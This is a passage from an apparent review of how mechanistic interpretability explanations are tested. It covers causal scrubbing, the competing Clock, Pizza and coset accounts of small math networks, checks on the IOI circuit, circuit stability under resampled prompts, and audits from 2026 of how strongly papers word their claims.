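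Nanda was enthusiastic about the method when Redwood announced it but worried that it might set the bar too high for something to count as a circuit. The induction results illustrate this concern. In the 2023 dialogue, one of the sceptics said that models don't have induction heads at all, meaning heads that induction explains well. Nanda agreed that these heads may do other things and that the mechanism may be messy, but still considered them evidence of real structure, because similar heads occur in many models and can be traced partly to their parameters. Both views are compatible with the 35% score, which is strong evidence that the standard account is incomplete but also shows that it captures part of what the heads do.

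Chan thought the IOI study was valuable because it had shown that researchers could find a circuit for a nontrivial behaviour in a real language model, and had encouraged many others to look for more. Chan cited Variengien's test as evidence that the circuit was probably incomplete in important ways, but pointed out that the researchers couldn't have run this check at the time, because their work had inspired causal scrubbing.

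### How far others took up the method

Other researchers used causal scrubbing, but mostly on very small models. In a reply to Shlegeris's review, one researcher reported writing a version by hand to check explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic and related tasks. The modular arithmetic explanation held up quite well. Two others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. These results show that the method does not reject every explanation, though nearly complete explanations are most feasible for toy models.

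Some of the most detailed outside work examined causal scrubbing itself. Scheurer and colleagues found their false positives using code, teaching materials and computing resources from Redwood. Jenner and colleagues compared causal scrubbing with causal abstraction and a third formal test. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, the automated search for circuits. The validation tools documented in *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* include scripts for causal scrubbing and activation patching.

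Practical difficulties probably discouraged some people from using causal scrubbing. Redwood's code wasn't public at first, and one reader wrote a limited substitute over a weekend. Before the official release, a team member advised others to write their own version because Redwood's was likely to be more trouble than it was worth.

Shlegeris also blamed incentives. Causal scrubbing takes some effort to implement and tends to make explanations look bad, so researchers have little reason to use it on their own work. Shlegeris added that the field wasn't very focused on checking whether explanations were faithful, and that Redwood hadn't persuaded many people that a low score meant an explanation was seriously wrong. Redwood's own uncertainty about what the scores meant probably also discouraged researchers from using the method, since someone who got 50% had no agreed way to tell whether to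 revise the explanation, abandon it or publish it.

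## Rival explanations and predictions about new inputs

A high score on a causal test is weak support for an explanation if a different explanation would have scored just as well. Suppose one researcher thinks GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences with the name that occurs only once, and another thinks it picks the name of whoever isn't giving. Both expect "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and both expect "John" if the second "John" is changed to "Mary", so patching between these two prompts can't show which explanation is right. But they disagree about "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the first researcher expects no clear preference, while the second still expects "Mary".

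Researchers have compared rival explanations most thoroughly in small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where they can check every possible input.

### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113. Three of the five researchers were independent and two were at Berkeley. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon memorised these and much later began to add the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

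According to the study, the trained network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same for b. It then combines them using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. With only one value of k, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The main network in the study used five values, and their scores peak together only at the right answer.

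Much of the evidence came directly from the weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts. The team used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's vectors for the input numbers had sizeable components at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. The matrix that turns MLP neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted waves in a + b explained over 90% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

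Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously damaged performance, but keeping only 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components lowered the loss by 70%. A network using an unrelated algorithm would be very unlikely to improve with so few components left.

The explanation also helped make sense of training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. Barez and colleagues describe a later account in which grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That account correctly predicted a new effect, "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution.

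The evidence was less direct for the middle step, in which the network combines waves in a and b into waves in a + b. A rival explanation appeared for this step.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock. They found that similar networks with fixed attention weights seemed to use a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza averages the points for a and b. Pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line.

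The two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both usually give the right answer the highest score, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of which one a network uses. The Pizza's scores include an extra factor that depends on the gap between the inputs a and b and is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

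Zhong and colleagues therefore checked whether the logit for the correct answer depended on the gap. In the network with fixed attention, it clearly did. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to zero at certain gaps, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the Clock might well have accepted 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

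Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded one of the original Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, grouped first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's combined response to all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts. The Clock would have put them all on the edge of a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

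*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that both kinds of network use the same method, an approximation to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. It described the first-layer neurons as adding a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, which is simpler than the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had fitted.

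All these accounts keep the waves and their frequencies, the best-supported parts of the original explanation, but they differ over the step in between. Networks can have similar first layers and still show the differences in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured.

### Two explanations for shuffling

The longest-running dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. The 120 permutations, combined in this way, form the group S₅.

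Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, a project supported by SERI MATS, explained these networks using representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. The simplest useful example is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network does three things:

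1. It converts the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The right answer makes this matrix the identity, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. The predicted scores for the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The network's input vectors used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number the two representations require. The researchers recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the MLP's activations almost perfectly. When they removed the part of the activations that carried the standard representation of ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

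This is a wider range of evidence than most circuit claims had. Even so, Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and proposed a different algorithm. They had noticed that each neuron's response to an input took only a few values. Permutations that gave the same value formed a coset, a set such as "all permutations that move the fifth item to first place".

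One example is a neuron that can be described as checking whether two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. Its response to the first shuffle depends on where that card goes, and its response to the second depends on which position's card ends up in position 1.

| Position in between | First shuffle moves card 5 here | Second shuffle moves the card here to position 1 |
|---|---|---|
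| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers. If the first shuffle moves card 5 to position 4 and the second moves the card in position 4 to position 1, the sum is 2 − 2, or 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in position 2 to position 1, the sum is 4, and the neuron fires. Later parts of the network then rule out every answer that moves card 5 to position 1. The neuron doesn't fire when the sum is negative, so other neurons must handle those cases. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the combined shuffle without any matrix multiplication.

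Stander and colleagues went through the earlier evidence and argued that most of it fitted both accounts:

| Evidence | Representations | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights concentrate on a few representations | Predicted | Expected, at least in part |
| Logits follow the predicted traces | Predicted | Also expected, since counting shared cosets gives correlated scores |
| Removing the identified parts ruins performance | Predicted | Predicted |
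| Neurons respond almost equally to all members of a coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Not predicted | Predicted |

In the last row, output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% for neurons with the same coset, and about zero for neurons whose cosets came from different but closely related subgroups. Stander and colleagues also found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. The earlier study had recovered ρ(ab) from the activations, but that doesn't show how the network computed it.

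Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by changing 128 trained networks. They predicted that reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions would do no harm, because two numbers that cancel would still cancel, but that reversing only one would severely damage performance. They also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would improve performance, because a neuron would then detect negative sums as well. All these predictions were correct, and the team became confident that it understood the mechanism.

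### A control for the rival explanation

The changes would have been a good test only if a network with a different algorithm responded differently. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried the same changes on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. They responded in much the same way:

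| Change | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two sets of input vectors | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

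Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had seemed to give especially strong evidence, because it lowered the loss, which the representation account didn't predict. Wu and colleagues explain the lower loss with simple algebra. ReLU(x) equals x/2 plus |x|/2, and in their account of the network the x/2 terms add up to zero across neurons. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which raises the probability the network assigns to correct answers.

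Passing these tests did little to support the coset account over others, although failing them would have counted heavily against it. The same control would be useful in studies of language models, where researchers can try a successful intervention on a model known to work differently before treating it as evidence for a mechanism.

Wu and colleagues then proposed an explanation that covers both earlier findings. The standard representation of S₅ can be pictured as a set of matrices, one for each permutation, that rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron applies a permutation's matrix to one of these vectors and measures the result along a fixed direction. The response is the same for all permutations that send the vector to the same place, which explains the cosets, and it is a linear function of the matrix, which explains the representations. Wu and colleagues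 proved that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it has both of these properties.

Wu and colleagues' explanation also accounts for Chughtai and colleagues' earlier finding that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. By their account, a complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100 because its smallest set of vectors has ten members. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest sets, unlike ranking them by dimension, gives the order of how often networks learned them.

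Later theory supports part of the account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's input and output weights line up in a simple pattern that Wu and colleagues had found by measurement. The theorem applies to any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their input instead of using ReLU, and it relies on an approximation that holds early in training.

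### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues also compared explanations by what each could be used to prove about a network's accuracy, an approach they took from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a network on all 14,400 pairs gives its accuracy on S₅, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with less computation, just as someone who knows that a shape is symmetrical needs to measure only half of it.

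For each network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, find a lower limit on the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to every wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

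If the idealised network gives the right answer a 6-logit lead, and its differences from the real network can reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network is certainly right. If they could reduce it by 7, the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer, though the real network may still give one. An incorrect explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the procedure always checks the idealised network against the real weights.

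Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for all of them. The new explanation gave an average of 50.4%, with about half the networks near 100% and the others near 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

Wu and colleagues did not derive a separate guarantee from the representation account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box and so leaves out details that a proof would need. They reported that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. They also warned against reading too much into a result of zero, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. All 100 networks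 showed the patterns that both earlier studies had described.

Many of the networks with poor guarantees did not match the new explanation. In some, a direction that should have been the same for all neurons varied between them, and in others some of the required neurons were missing. In the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. An average over ordinary ablation scores might never have revealed that the explanation applied to only about half the networks.

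*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such proofs reward an explanation for being simple as well as accurate. This answers the complaint that an explanation can get a perfect causal scrubbing score by saying that everything matters, since such an explanation would save no computation. But nobody has shown that the method can work for large language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance* applied it to one-layer attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and even there, small errors with no clear structure added up and weakened the guarantees.

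### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Researchers can't check a language model on every input, but they can use an explanation to predict how the model will behave on a new kind of input. Wang and colleagues did this with the IOI circuit. The circuit detects the repeated name and steers the model away from it, so repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. To test this, they wrote prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, like the one at the start of this section. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors didn't come simply from adding a sentence.

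This is better evidence about the mechanism than another ablation score on the original prompts, because the prediction could easily have failed. But it is fairly weak evidence for the details of the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and anyone who suspected that the model outputs the unrepeated name would probably have tried them. The circuit predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The model still preferred "Mary" more than three quarters of the time, so "the name that occurs only once" can't be the whole rule. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis didn't cover.

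### What a component does on other text

New inputs can also show that a label is too narrow. Head 1.4 performed two functions in the docstring circuit, which made the circuit's discoverers suspect that it had others. Jett Janiak, Chris Mathwin and Stefan Heimersheim investigated this in *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer* (2023), using 5,000 prompts from the model's training distribution. They used simple rules to sort the head's roughly five million attention patterns and found many more behaviours, including one involving code indentation. They wrote prompts to study three of the behaviours and found that each affected the model's performance.

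The docstring labels may well be right for docstrings, but "carries information about the previous argument" leaves out most of what the head does. Researchers can't discover this in a circuit study by testing more prompts of the same kind.

Looking at ordinary text led to a better description of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the head across the model's training distribution and found that its effect on names was a special case of copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely, which stops the model from copying too readily.

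To test the account, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers an earlier word's logit when the head attends to that same word, and only when the model was already predicting the word strongly. They replaced the rest of the head's output with averages. This preserved 77% of the head's effect, where 0% means replacing its whole output with its average. The score covers a far wider range of text than the IOI circuit's 87%, but it measures only one head, with the rest of the model left intact. Nearly a quarter of the effect remains unexplained and could include other functions.

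### Looking for the worst inputs

A researcher can also look for inputs on which an explanation fails. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso did this for the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). Using resample ablation, they compared each circuit's full set of output probabilities with the model's and examined the inputs where the two differed most. The IOI and docstring circuits behaved quite differently from the model on some normal examples of their own tasks.

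This test is harder than those in the original studies because it compares every word the model might produce, not just the two names. A single bad result may also depend on an unlucky choice of replacement prompt. But a researcher who wants to rely on a circuit to rule out some behaviour needs to know about the exceptions. A search can find failures but can't show that there are no others. A compact proof can guarantee success on some inputs, but it doesn't cover the rest.

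### When several explanations pass

Sometimes many explanations survive because researchers' criteria allow them, rather than because researchers have overlooked a test that would separate them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have many valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the same network and one algorithm could fit in several places.

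A tiny network shows how this happens. Suppose its inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂, and the network answers "true" if this is above 0.5. The second neuron detects when both inputs are 1. The first might count the 1s or check whether there are any.

If the unit only checks whether any input is 1, its activation on (1, 1), which is 2, should be interchangeable with its activation on (1, 0), which is 1. Swapping them changes the output on (1, 1) from 0 to −1 and on (1, 0) from 1 to 2, but the network's final answer stays the same in both cases. Both interpretations therefore pass if the researcher scores only the final answer, but only the counting interpretation passes if the exact outputs are compared.

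A stricter criterion removes some of the alternatives but won't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour. In this example, either interpretation predicts the answer on all four inputs. But someone planning to change the network's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 would need to know what the first neuron's values mean.

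## Which checks were common and which were missing

Most of the independent studies described so far intervened on the model. Far fewer compared their result with a random alternative, repeated it in a second model or reported how much it varied across prompts.

### Nine checks in eight studies

The table below covers eight of the studies discussed most fully above, which make different kinds of claims. Three propose circuits in language models. The other five concern the " an" neuron, Cunningham and colleagues' dictionary of features, Chughtai and colleagues' networks for combining permutations ("Groups"), the copy suppression head, and Mathwin and Corlouer's hackathon circuit for "he" and "she" ("Pronouns").

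"Yes" means that the study reported the check, and "Part" means that it reported a narrower version, such as removing a few heads instead of the whole circuit. A dash means that the table lists no such check for the study, but someone may still have run it, because some results sit in appendices, notebooks or forum comments. The last row covers what other researchers did later.

| Check | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than | " an" neuron | Dictionary | Groups | Copy suppression | Pronouns |
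|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the proposed part | Part | Part | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes | – |
| Keeping only the proposed part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | – | Part | – |
| Testing separate paths | Part | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Part |
| Random or arbitrary alternatives | Part | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| New or reworded text | Part | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Yes | – |
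| Second model or training run | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Spread across prompts or features | Yes | – | – | – | Part | – | – | – |
| A tested rival | Yes | Part | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| Re-test by other researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | – | Part |

These are mostly well-known studies, which are more likely to be re-tested, so the table does not show how common each check was in the field. For a typical weekend project, the last row would probably be empty.

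In the table, the checks that researchers most often ran on their own work were removing the proposed part and keeping only that part. Six studies get at least partial credit for each. Two get at least partial credit for testing a second model, and two for reporting spread. The greater-than study, by Hanna and colleagues, has the most "Yes" marks.

The marks don't show how demanding each check was. Miller and Neo get a "Yes" for running 10 million tokens through the model, but their causal evidence came from one pair of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions, but not with features from a model with random weights, which turned out to be the harder comparison.

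### What a random circuit would score

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for one of their labels, the name mover. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The rate was above 95% for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Without the figure for an average head, readers couldn't tell whether copying names is unusual or something that most heads do.

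Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the same idea to whole circuits. They tested the IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction circuits, along with two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers. They represented each circuit as a set of connections and took their experimental settings from Conmy and colleagues' work on ACDC.

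Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the whole model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, what remains of the model has a score that is statistically unrelated to the whole model's score on the same prompt.
- Minimality: every connection matters. To find out how much an unnecessary connection matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new connections. A real connection should nearly always have a larger effect.

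| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deliberately built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt, not by how much. It would therefore fail a circuit that scored 0.01 logits too high on every prompt but pass one that scored 3 logits too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. Passing means only that the test found no clear departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss such a departure.

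The minimality failures are more informative. The team removed connections one after another, starting with those that seemed to matter least. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's had little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with both circuits' good scores when run alone, since unnecessary connections don't lower the score in that test.

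Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that checked only whether a circuit beats random ones. They drew 100 random circuits at a time. The proposed circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat even those with 90%.

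The 90% figure is less surprising than it sounds. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each one with a probability of 0.9, the circuit will contain all 50 only about once in 200 tries. The result still rules out the worst possibility, that these circuits are no better than arbitrary pieces of the model.

Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. Strangely, when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage on removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by. Li and Subramani later found that removing another task's circuit often does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own, which supports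 this conclusion.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Researchers usually publish one circuit, found with one set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat such a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey, and ask how much it would have differed with another sample.

Researchers first measured the effect of single connections in GPT-2 small by patching each one exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half of its average. With fast approximations to patching, which most researchers use in larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

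Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but a circuit also needs a cut-off for which connections to include. Suppose a connection has an average effect of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 0.007. The connection is safely in the circuit if the cut-off is 0.05, but has only about an even chance of being included if the cut-off is 0.10. A model with many connections near the cut-off will therefore yield a different circuit for each new set of prompts, even if its strongest connections never change.

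To measure the result, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping. They ran the whole search on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits A and B using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two identical circuits score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and matching a verb to its subject, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. The averages were:

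| Source of variation | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 14. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than writing new ones, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrapped dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh set of the same size.

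The choice of method mattered even more. The team compared seven versions of the search on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so there was almost no reason to prefer one over another based on performance. Yet one of the six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the team's reference circuit. Researchers who tried only one of these two versions could have published nearly the same score but described a different mechanism, depending on which version they used.

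The corresponding IOI results are weaker evidence. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and failed to match the model on at least 69% of prompts. Bad circuits may well differ from each other more than good ones do, and the index varies a lot when circuits are so small.

Méloux and colleagues studied a family of fast automated methods and did not re-test the hand-built circuits of 2022 to 2024. Human researchers may be better at recognising which connections belong together, but those who search by hand also average over a limited set of prompts and decide where to stop. The Jaccard index gives a trivial connection the same weight as a crucial one, so circuits that overlap poorly could still share a stable core. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets.

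Better methods can reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that makes circuits substantially more stable when the prompts change but the wording style doesn't. When rephrasing changes the circuit, the paper attributes this to the model itself, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, a more careful search won't produce a single small circuit for the task. The IOI team had suspected something similar.

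*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats the spread of scores across individual prompts as less of a concern, arguing that extremely bad scores often come from how researchers define the measure, not from a fault in the circuit. Miller and colleagues' scores in the tens of thousands of percent are an obvious example. This is a good reason to choose a better measure of spread, such as the average absolute error, but not to stop reporting the spread.

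### Second models and outside re-tests

A circuit found in one model might be an accident of that model's training. A number called a seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. Retraining the same architecture with another seed gives a model that behaves similarly but may work differently inside.

Testing whether a circuit also appears in another model takes little work when other models of the same size are available. In a hackathon project, Mathwin looked for an IOI circuit in Battlestar, a separately trained version of GPT-2 small. Mathwin describes the project as an informal investigation, but a newcomer can do this kind of follow-up in a weekend because the task, prompts and patching code already exist.

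*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can produce different features, so a feature from a single run may reflect the autoencoder as much as the model. It recommends checking whether a feature recurs across several runs. Cunningham and colleagues found interpretable features in two models, but this doesn't show that a second run on either model would find the same features.

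*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also distinguishes replication, which repeats a study exactly, from reproduction, which repeats it under different conditions. Most re-tests of the circuits in the table are closer to reproduction. Miller and colleagues kept the proposed IOI circuit and changed the scoring. Stander and colleagues trained their own networks on permutations and found a different algorithm. Re-tests like these can reveal more than an exact repeat, but when the result changes, the cause is harder to find.

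The people who ran the re-tests were often close to the original researchers. Variengien, who ran causal scrubbing on the IOI circuit, had co-written the IOI paper. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of Shi's co-authors, had helped develop both causal scrubbing and ACDC. They still reported unwelcome results, but researchers who use the same tools and prompts can miss the same problems.

Re-tests are also easy to miss. Variengien's causal scrubbing result appeared as a comment under a forum post, so someone reading only the conference paper would not see it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a public platform for such results, partly because researchers currently get little credit for checking a small part of someone else's paper. The platform would need many researchers to use it, and its proponents had not yet tested whether they would.

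### The audits of 2026

Three papers in 2026 examined the field's standards more broadly. They measured different things, and only two looked at a sample of papers.

Joshi and colleagues reported in February that roughly half of the 186 claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, overseen by people, read the papers, picked out the claims and rated 53.5% of them this way. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims separately, and their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5's own figure fell to 41.9% with a fixed set of instructions.

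People wrote the definitions and reviewed the worked examples. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. But all seven models agreed on the strength of a claim's wording only about a third of the time, below the level of agreement the team set in advance. The models had probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature, so they could agree and still be wrong.

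The rating rules were strict. They treated "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit would work, although authors often mean only "the circuit we found". A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower the rating. The paper's rating guide puts "encodes" on the highest rung of the causal ladder, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, the lowest rung. Reclassifying the claims that depended only on conventional phrasing lowered the main figure to 47.0%.

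The rates by type of paper may be more useful than the overall rate. Circuit discovery papers had the highest average, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. This makes sense, because someone who reports how well a monitoring tool works has less need for verbs like "computes" or "moves". Joshi and colleagues did not publish the list of papers, so nobody outside the team can work out separate rates for independent and company studies.

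In May 2026, Lin and Liu argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a good test score establishes a mechanism only under certain conditions, which they call identification assumptions. For example, when researchers patch a direction and the output changes, they have to assume that the patch didn't act through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

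Lin and Liu examined ten papers, with a single person doing the rating:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on these assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could show the claim to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a test score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

For the first question, "partly" means the paper discusses some assumptions elsewhere. Two of the ten papers came from Anthropic. The other eight came from nonprofits, mentorship programmes and universities. They include the IOI study, ACDC, Makelov and colleagues' work on misleading patches, and Huang and colleagues' test of neuron labels.

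The first row is believable but not very damning, since few papers in any branch of machine learning have a section with that title. The second row is harder to accept. The audit gives the IOI study a "no", although Wang and colleagues ran a worst-case search for gaps in their circuit and found evidence against their claim. Lin and Liu also say the study patched 10 attention heads, when the circuit has 26, which casts some doubt on how closely they read it.

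In a second audit, two people rated each of 30 papers from its title, abstract and basic publication details. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this is very weak evidence that the papers lack one, because an abstract wouldn't normally mention it. The raters often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a test score for an argument, depending on how they settled disagreements. The article doesn't list the 30 papers, so readers can't tell how many were independent.

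*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* followed in June. It offers guidelines rather than an audit of sampled papers, and its main example of why the field needs guidelines is the dispute over permutation networks. It also describes an imaginary audit of a model that flags heart attacks. The study in the example uses sensible prompts and its results replicate, but it measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that the study treated as important have no effect or the opposite effect.

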